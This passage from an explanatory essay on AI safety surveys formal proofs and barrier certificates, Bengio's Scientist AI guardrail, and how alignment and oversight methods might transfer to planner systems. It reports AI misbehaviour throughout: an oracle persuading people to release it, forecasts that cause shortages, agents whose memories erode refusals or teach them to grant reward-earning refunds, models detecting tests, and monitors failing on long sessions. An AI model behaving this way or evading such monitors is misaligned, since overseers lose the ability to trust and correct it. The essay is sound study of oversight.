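Dickson doubted that AI would make formal verification much better before it was too late. The machine-checked proofs of 2026, such as Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, weaken part of that argument. AI can now find proofs of statements that experts failed to prove for decades, and a small program can check those proofs. The effort needed to find a proof, which used to rise steeply with the size of a system, should fall a lot.

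Ammann is particularly interested in certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. A barrier certificate is one example. It is a function *B* of a system's state that is positive in every dangerous state, starts at zero or below, and can never become positive. If these conditions hold, the system never reaches a dangerous state. For a robot travelling at speed *v*, at distance *d* from a bed, with brakes that slow it at a rate *b*, a suitable function is

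$$B = \frac{v^2}{2b} - d$$

*B* is the robot's stopping distance minus the distance it has left. At 2 metres per second and 5 metres from the bed, with *b* equal to 1 metre per second squared, *B* is 2 − 5 = −3. If the robot brakes fully when *B* reaches zero, its stopping distance and the remaining distance shrink at the same rate, so *B* stays at zero. When a neural network controls the robot, a second network can learn a suitable *B*, and a checker can then confirm that it meets the conditions. The certificate still depends on the assumed braking rate, so it does not protect against worn brakes.

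If proofs took less work, engineers could use them to compensate for some modelling errors. They could prove the same property for every braking rate between two limits, and repeat the proof after each software update. This would cover uncertainty they know about, but it would not have revealed the typing errors, because no version of the model included them. Ammann also wants running systems to check their observations against the model, but the robot with the misfiled prescription would observe a matching wristband and a normal delivery, so this check would miss the error.

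Dalrymple points out that proofs are also harder to cheat than tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But a system can still meet a badly written specification in a useless way. For example, a robot that never opens a drawer satisfies the rule "open a drawer only after a successful scan". If an AI also writes the assumptions and two of them contradict each other, the checker will accept a proof of anything. Ammann concludes that as proof search grows, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is developing tools to help people audit them.

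Another open question in the thesis is whether alignment methods will keep working across a change of paradigm. Ammann isn't sure they will, and the programme relies on AI agents to help write models and proofs. If planners replaced language models, the proof checkers would work as before, but people might find it harder to tell the new systems what to prove.

### A predictor that doesn't pursue outcomes

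Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a different safeguard, Scientist AI, which is meant to understand the world without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the idea. He founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

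Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as a combination of intelligence, ways to act, and goals. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. They compare this to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall but have no preference about whether it hits someone.

In the hospital, the system would work in these steps:

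1. Software rewrites the training text to record who claimed what. The note "drip attached" becomes "a nurse wrote at 14:05 that the drip was attached". Whether the drip really was attached becomes a separate, unknown fact.
2. A neural network called the predictor learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given the evidence.
3. A second component, the explainer, suggests intermediate statements that might help, such as "the pump alarm sounded at 14:07". The predictor estimates how likely these are and uses them in its answer.
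4. Ordinary code, called the scaffold, puts questions to the predictor and decides what to do with the answers. One of its jobs is to act as a guardrail for another AI system, such as the one driving the robot.

The rewriting is meant to keep the predictor from absorbing people's motives and errors along with their knowledge. If a million web pages claimed that the Earth is flat, the predictor would learn about people who make that claim but wouldn't necessarily treat the claim as true. Bengio (2025) said in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie.

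The same step addresses the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator. A user could ask whether the drip is attached instead of what a nurse would say about it. But most training text contains claims rather than verified facts, so the predictor might learn to treat "the drip is attached" as "a careful nurse would say so". In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) expect the predictor to learn the real meaning because one fact can explain many pieces of evidence, including the note, the alarm and the amount of fluid left in the bag. They present this as an assumption to test and accept that their design only partly solves the problem.

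### Keeping several theories in play

A guardrail that relies on one theory of the world fails when that theory is wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore keep many theories and weight each by how well it fits the data. They assume that one of the theories is right, but not that anyone knows which. Averaging the theories' predictions could let the wrong ones outweigh the right one, while always using the most pessimistic theory would block nearly every action.

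Their compromise picks the theory τ with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm:

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau \; P(\tau \mid D)\; P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D)$$

*D* is the data so far and *x* is the proposed action in its context. The guardrail then uses that theory's estimate of harm. Suppose the robot wants to pass close to a patient with a walking frame:

| Theory | Predicted harm | Weight at first | Product | Weight after more data | Product |
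|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient steps aside easily | 0.1% | 70% | 0.0007 | 74.9% | 0.0007 |
| The patient steps aside slowly | 2% | 25% | 0.0050 | 25% | 0.0050 |
| The patient can't step aside | 40% | 5% | 0.0200 | 0.1% | 0.0004 |

At first the guardrail uses the last theory's estimate of a 40% chance of harm, although the weighted average is about 2.6%. After more observations, it uses the middle theory's estimate of 2%.

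Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that with enough independent observations from the same source, the chosen theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The result requires the true theory to be on the list with some weight from the start, and it doesn't specify how many observations are enough. If the real danger is that the robot will catch the patient's drip line, and no theory on the list includes drip lines, the guarantee doesn't apply. The insulin proof has the same weakness, although a system that can consider any statement in ordinary language may have a longer list of theories than an engineer would write.

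### How the veto works

The guardrail compares the chance of harm *H* if the agent acts with the chance if it holds back. It makes the comparison in log-odds, where logit *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{act}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{hold back})$$

*Q* is the predictor's estimate, and the guardrail blocks the action if Δ reaches a chosen threshold. If a shortcut raises the chance of an injury from 0.5% to 2%, Δ is about 1.4, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the shortcut. The rule assumes that not acting is the cautious choice, which may be false for a robot carrying insulin that someone urgently needs.

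Small risks can also add up. Suppose each of 100 actions raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05. Each would pass on its own, but together they would multiply the odds by about 148, turning a risk of 1 in 10,000 into one of about 1.5%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this and require separate evidence that a whole series of approved actions is safe enough.

### When predictions change what they predict

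Scientist AI depends on keeping prediction separate from agency, but *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) pointed out that even a perfectly isolated AI affects the world through its answers, and could use them to persuade people to release it. One remedy it proposes is to restrict the AI to a short list of answers that people consider safe. A guardrail that can answer only "allow" or "block" comes close to this, though the explainer's written arguments would give the system more influence.

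Forecasts can also make themselves come true. Suppose the hospital displays a daily forecast of the chance that a ward will run out of insulin. If the forecast is below 50%, nobody worries and the chance is 10%. If it is higher, nurses stockpile insulin and the chance rises to 99%. A displayed forecast of either 10% or 99% would therefore be accurate. A predictor rewarded for later accuracy would favour 99%, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict, and would thereby cause a shortage.

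LawZero proposes never letting the effects of a released prediction influence training, a property it calls consequence invariance. In training, the predictor answers questions of the form "if the displayed forecast were 10%, how likely would a shortage be?" The scaffold then uses a written rule to choose among the forecasts that would prove accurate, such as preferring the least harmful one. Someone still has to choose between outcomes, but the choice is in code that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

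### Whether goals could arise in training

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also consider whether a predictor could acquire goals by accident. A randomly initialized network has no coherent goals, and perfect training would produce a neutral predictor. The danger lies between these two points, when the network is capable but imperfect. To cause a major disaster despite the guardrail, they argue, it would have to underestimate harm many times, in exactly the cases that would lead to the disaster. Few networks would do this by chance, and no part of the training rewards it.

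They express this as a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Randomly initialized networks are first grouped by how well they fit the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous network would be at most one in a billion.

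LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this work as a fundamental shift in building safe AI. But the inequality follows almost immediately from the definitions, and nobody has measured *C* or *R* for a real system. Red-teamers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't show that *R* is small.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues illustrate the argument with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is

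$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and a neural network's errors probably wouldn't be independent. A network that had learned the false general rule that gradual flattery is harmless could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. The share of dangerous predictors might then be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, even without a hidden goal.

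Consequence invariance still distinguishes the predictor from current language models, which developers train heavily on the results of their actions. The drawback is that LawZero can't use that kind of training on its predictor. The rule also has to cover the company's decisions as well as the algorithm. If developers kept whichever version of the predictor led to the results their customers liked best, they would be selecting it for its consequences.

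### Attaching a planner to the predictor

Even a neutral predictor can become part of an agent. A user could write a short program that uses it to predict the results of 1,000 plans, then carries out the plan with the best predicted result. Together they would form a world-model planner, which, like others of its kind, would tend to choose plans whose results the predictor overestimates. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents.

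Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual questions, forbid questions about what an agent would do, and filter out dangerous requests. This would stop some misuse, but many questions about behaviour can be rephrased as factual questions. Instead of asking what a good dispatcher would do, a user can ask which route gets the insulin to bed 12 soonest.

Bengio is also moving towards agents. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that the honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The formal paper that followed in July covers a single predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on it to later work.

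Bengio thinks an AI system that imitates people may learn human drives such as self-preservation, whereas Byrnes credits imitation with keeping language models fairly benign. Both could be right as long as the predictor only answers questions, because a system that chooses no actions has less need of human norms. Once someone adds a planner, the combined system searches for ways to get results, without any tendency to behave as people do. Byrnes fears this case most, and the guardrail would be the main protection against it.

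### What LawZero has tested

Nobody has yet published a test of a complete Scientist AI. The experiments listed on LawZero's research page studied existing language models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, so they aren't evidence that the new design works. Researchers masked some of a model's internal activations, or added noise to them, while it processed a particular sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly. Masking of this kind is a common training technique, so a model might be able to tell that it is in training, which matters for safety.

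LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components of the system. Be Giant reports that the first working products should appear in 2027, and that the system will first be used to check the actions of models such as Claude and Gemini. In the introduction to the interview, Wiblin mentions critics who worry that the system will arrive too late to matter.

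### Doing the same checks with a language model

A hospital could set up a similar guardrail today by asking a language model how likely each proposed action is to cause harm. This guardrail would already have broad knowledge of hospitals, but similar compulsory checks had mixed results in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to learn from human text what people value and how to interpret questions put in words, without learning to behave as people do. This could make it suitable as a guardrail. A language model trained on human approval may give answers that people want to hear, and if it helps to check a copy of itself, it may miss the same errors as the copy. But Scientist AI would also learn from human records, so it could miss some of those errors too.

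Another difficulty is that the guardrail may need to be as intelligent as the agent it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the question of why anyone would then run the untrusted agent at all. A less intelligent guardrail can sometimes be enough, since checking a plan may be easier than inventing one, but that is far from certain for plans with unfamiliar effects. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent checks, so that one mistaken forecast isn't enough to let a harmful action through.

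A safety system based on formal proofs can combine the two kinds of guardrail. A language model can write the world model and the specification, people can audit them, and a proof checker can then verify any agent's actions. This works best for software and for simple physical rules, such as a limit on the robot's speed. For harms that nobody can define formally, such as frightening a patient, the hospital would still depend on learned judgement.

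Researchers could test some of LawZero's ideas without building a new kind of system. They could train two otherwise identical language models, one on ordinary text and one on text rewritten to show who claimed what, and compare them on questions people often get wrong. They could then use each model, and eventually Scientist AI, as a guardrail on the same 10,000 proposed actions with known results. If every guardrail blocked the same share of harmless actions, the one that let through the fewest harmful actions would be the best at ordinary checking. Researchers could then repeat the test with a planner that searches for plans each guardrail will approve, to measure how much of that protection remains when an agent has a reason to find the guardrail's mistakes.

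## Which present methods of alignment and oversight would carry over

If planners replaced language models, developers could keep some of their present alignment methods, depending on what each one requires. Some methods work only on a system that uses language, while others need only behaviour that people can observe. Many also rely on the assumption that what a system learns in training, or does in a test, extends to new situations much as it does in today's language models.

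### What each method needs

| Method | Does the trained or tested system need language? | What else the method relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | People can judge the behaviour, and the lesson extends to new cases |
| Training on written principles | Yes | The system connects the words to its own choices |
| Honesty training | Yes | Honesty about facts people can check extends to facts they can't |
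| Behavioural evaluation | No | Conduct in tests predicts conduct in use |
| Automated auditing | No, but the auditor does | The auditor can set up realistic situations |
| Debate | No, but the debaters and the judge do | The judge can check the debaters' claims |

Researchers used human feedback to train AI systems before they applied it to chatbots. In 2017, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people to compare pairs of short video clips. Nurses could compare clips of the hospital robot in the same way. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that human feedback and interpretability methods should transfer straightforwardly between language models and systems like MuZero.

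Byrnes expects training on human feedback to carry over, but not its good results. In a language model, he says, human feedback is a "gentle thumb on the scale" that favours some habits from pretraining over others. In a system that learns only by reinforcement, the same feedback would have to build all the behaviour. Byrnes imagines a critic pointing out that a language model pushed too hard towards a high score just prints one word over and over, which is harmless. He replies that the penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour keeps a language model competent, but would stop a system that starts with no abilities from gaining any, so its developers would want to weaken the penalty.

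To train a language model on written principles, developers have a language model grade answers against a list of rules, then train on the grades. The grader could also score a planner's conduct, but the planner would receive only a number, so the principles would become one more learned objective. A language model can also reread a rule such as "respect patients' privacy" and reason about what it means in a case that no grader foresaw, which a planner with only the score can't do.

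Of the present methods, honesty training depends most directly on language. In one version, developers ask a model to list any rules it broke during a task and reward it for accurate admissions. A world-model planner makes no statements that developers could train to be honest. They could attach a network that answers questions about the planner's latent state, but that network might learn to give answers that people would believe instead of accurate ones.

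### Tests that need only behaviour

Suppose the hospital runs 3,000 simulated deliveries, chosen at random from the situations the robot will meet, and the robot harms nobody. If its true rate of harm were one delivery in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

$$0.999^{3{,}000} \approx 5\%$$

The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is lower, whether the robot runs on a planner or a language model. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as escaping from a sandbox, would also carry over, because they measure what a system achieves.

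In automated auditing, a language model invents situations, tries them on another system and follows up on anything suspicious. Many current tools do this through conversation. To audit a hospital robot's planner, the language model would need control of a simulated ward, where it could close a corridor or put a patient in the robot's way. Developers would have to build that simulator, but they could reuse much of the auditor's skill at inventing difficult cases.

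A passed test is evidence only about the behaviour it checks. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes 500 changes to computer programs that altered documented behaviour while every existing test still passed. In one example, a scoring program that should have required exact answers began to accept similar ones. An untested change like this could go unnoticed in any architecture.

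### When a familiar test stops predicting

A test can run correctly on a planner without predicting how the planner will behave. Suppose a personality test reliably identifies language models that flatter their users. It probably works because a model's answers and its later behavior come from the same learned character. A planner may have no such character, so if it gives way to an insistent visitor in a simulation, the cause might be a single badly set weight that has no bearing on how it treats patients.

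The same doubt applies to model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad habit or a hidden goal. Researchers then study how it spreads or challenge another team to find it. They could repeat many of these experiments on a planner, but the results might not mean the same thing. Training a language model on insecure code can make it behave maliciously on unrelated tasks, whereas a faulty cost for one task might affect only that task. If researchers hid a bad goal in a planner's cost function, another team could find it by reading the function. A more realistic exercise would hide the fault in the critic, for example by training it on records in which nobody complained about late deliveries to one ward.

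Engineers could measure whether an old test still works. They would train 20 versions of the planner with different data and cost functions, give each version the test, and watch all 20 in a simulated hospital under varied conditions. If the versions with the worst test scores also behaved worst, the test would be worth keeping. They would need to repeat this after a major change in the planner's abilities.

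Any of these results would be less reliable if the system could tell a test from real use. Recent Claude models sometimes write that they are being tested, which at least warns the testers. A planner could learn to tell a simulator from a hospital ward without saying so.

Present methods are most likely to carry over to a new system that is about as capable as today's language models and that developers can train to do specific things. Language-model research could also help because language models will probably help design and check whatever replaces them. A misaligned model could sabotage that work, and an overconfident one could declare a planner safe too early. A well-aligned model would be more useful to safety researchers, but also to anyone trying to build a powerful planner quickly.

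### Debate and other help from AI

AI-assisted supervision is meant for work that people can't easily judge alone. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. The debaters could argue about a plan the hospital robot has proposed, so the planner would not need to produce language.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate with questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate improved the answers of human judges. Its effects on weaker language models ranged from significant improvement to a decline in accuracy, with no comparable gain in most settings. This is a problem for plans to automate supervision by replacing slow, expensive human judges with weaker models.

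*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain why the results vary. On programming and logic tasks, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In two pairings of models, debate had no effect, and the judges checked much less once they had seen a critique. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, so long exchanges may not be worthwhile.

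These conditions would be harder to meet for a planner. A language model can know more about code than a weak judge does, but it may understand a planner's latent states no better than the judge. The language model would need tools to change the scene and rerun the planner, and the judge would have to look at the results.

### Supervising a system that keeps learning

Byrnes gives three objections to using weaker, trusted AIs to supervise stronger ones. The first is that developers have no suitable AI to start with. In 2025 he thought language models were basically fine but not competent enough to make much difference. Their mathematical discoveries in 2026 make it hard to keep doubting their competence, and the attack on a real software project in July is a reason to be less sure that they are fine.

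His second objection is to having a weaker AI spot-check one in every 1,000 of a stronger system's decisions. Byrnes imagines a system that has spent six months working out the strategy for a new company. Each decision builds on what the system has learned, so a supervisor without that knowledge can't judge a decision in isolation.

For example, a hospital robot might always deliver to bed 12 last. It may have learned that the patient is at physiotherapy until eleven, or that the nurse there never complains about late deliveries. To tell which, a supervisor checking the robot's 10,000th decision may need to know what it learned from the previous 9,999. Checking ten decisions could then take nearly as much work as checking all 10,000.

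The third objection is that if a supervisor does learn all this, it will change too. It will acquire the same new concepts and see the same new options, so developers will have less reason to trust it than they did at the start.

Language-model agents with long memories offer a partial test. Most keep their parameters fixed and store their experience as text. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments, and proposes better memories without changing the underlying model. These agents are therefore a much milder case than the one Byrnes has in mind.

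Even so, monitors have trouble following them. Sun and colleagues collected 100 real programming sessions in which a user objected to something an agent had done. They gave each of eight monitor models the history up to that point and asked it to identify the decision the user should check. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1. On average, three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. Arranging the evidence into a graph of linked actions raised the average for the longest third to 53%.

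The test counted only one decision per session, so a monitor could score lower for flagging a different but reasonable concern. Still, these monitors were given the whole record, and the longest sessions were only around 86,000 tokens, while the Claude model that found the 3-SAT algorithm wrote roughly 160 times as many.

Memory can also change which requests an agent refuses. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent gather strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. Its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although the model's parameters stayed the same. These results come from 2025 models, so the exact rates may be out of date.

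The researchers simulated 100 rounds of work for their customer-service agent and gave it the same kind of safety test every ten rounds. It did well until round 60, when its conduct suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A supervisor who spot-checked that refund might have seen only a generous decision.

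But the repeated tests revealed the change within ten rounds, and the agent's logs revealed the cause. Byrnes is right that checking single decisions isn't enough, but supervisors of language-model agents have other ways to find the problem. Supervisors could run the same repeated tests on a planner. But if the planner stored its experience in its parameters, they would find no sentence about refunds to explain the change.

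Smaller shifts may be harder to notice. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's general preferences, such as impatience or a wish to save money. In tasks where those preferences didn't apply, the models chose worse tool settings 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. Similarly, a hospital robot that remembers that the kitchen staff like fast deliveries might shorten its wristband check.

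Memories can also become inaccurate without any new experience. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this happens when an agent repeatedly summarises them. "Deliver after breakfast if the patient feels sick" could become "deliver after breakfast", and later "no hurry". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that gradual drift may produce no detectable anomaly at any single step. It cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

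The third objection has had less direct testing. Memories alone changed Shao and colleagues' agents, so they might also change a supervisor that read them. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that misconduct can spread from one agent to others as they learn from experience. A warning helped a little when Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories only as references, raising its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

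The hospital could use a fresh copy of the supervisor for each check and delete its notes afterwards. This would stop the changes from building up, but each copy would have to study the history again. Human supervisors also change, for different reasons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents with current designs makes people worse at oversight. For example, a nurse who has approved 500 sensible routes may barely look at the next one.

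With continual learning, as Byrnes acknowledges, the reward function can correct a system's estimate of how good an action was after the system takes it, so a mistake need not last. This doesn't help when the first mistake is irreversible, such as giving a patient the wrong drug, or when the system avoids the experience that would correct its estimate.

### Mixed systems

Planners are more likely to be combined with language models than to replace them completely. Greenblatt expects that if systems like MuZero become important again, they will probably use language models as components. Such a system can appear to keep all the benefits of a language model while keeping only some of them.

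In one arrangement, the language model sets goals for the planner. Human feedback, written principles and honesty training would still work on the language model, and it could ask a nurse to clarify a request. But this training wouldn't change the planner. Suppose a nurse tells the robot to "keep bed 12 calm", and the language model gives the planner the goal of a low heart rate and little noise. The planner might park the robot in the doorway so that visitors can't get in. The goal is sensible and the planner achieves it, so both components could pass separate tests. Engineers would therefore have to test the whole system.

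How often the language model sets a goal also matters. If it set a new goal every ten seconds, it would make 2,880 choices in an eight-hour shift, and its habits would shape much of what the robot does. If it set one goal for the whole shift, the planner would decide nearly everything. Frequent goals keep more of the natural-language prior but leave the planner less room to find long-term plans, and those plans may be why the hospital wanted a planner.

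The language model could instead explain the planner's decisions. It could still answer follow-up questions in plain words, and honesty training could discourage it from saying things it has reason to think false. But even an honest model could misread the planner's latent state and give a false reason for the route, so the hospital would still need checks such as swapping patients for wheelchairs.

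In a third arrangement, people correct the planner's world model in words. *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model for a game on a 10-by-10 grid, where a player carries a message to a goal while avoiding an enemy. A short manual describes each character's role and how it moves. For each character, the network finds the sentence that mentions it and uses the rest of that sentence to predict what the character will do. The network learned from about 100,000 recorded games and their manuals.

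Zhang and colleagues then gave an agent an unfamiliar game and let it practise only inside the world model. A simulated expert suggested better actions for the imagined situations. Afterwards, the agent played the real game, where a perfect run earns 1.5 points and hitting the enemy subtracts one.

| World model | Average score, new mix of characters | Average score, new mix with new roles or movements |
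|---|---|---|
| Ignores the manual | 0.75 | −0.21 |
| Standard transformer that reads the manual | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues' model | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Model given a perfect reading of the manual | 1.04 | 0.91 |

In the harder games, their model closed about three-quarters of the gap between ignoring the manual and reading it perfectly. The test was much simpler than a busy ward, because manuals stood in for human corrections and the network received the characters already separated from one another. But if someone tells a robot's world model that the floor is slippery, that correction can improve its plans for every task, without separate feedback for each one.

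These corrections mostly change the planner's predictions. In the game, calling a character an enemy also changed the predicted score, because the model had learned that enemies reduce the score. In the hospital, telling the robot that the patient in bed 12 is frail might make it predict a fall, but it would slow down only if its cost function penalized falls.

### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders need to know how a product works to judge which methods would carry over to it. World Labs describes Atlas as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer" that it pretrained from scratch. The company says Atlas can follow complex written prompts when it generates images, so some methods that need language may apply to it.

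For a planner built on such a model, outsiders would also need to know what scores its plans, whether the system keeps learning after release, and which records of its decisions they can inspect. As of September, AMI Labs was still not discussing its product plans, so outsiders have mostly had to rely on its founders' published research. Behavioural tests require less disclosure because anyone with enough access to the finished product can run them.
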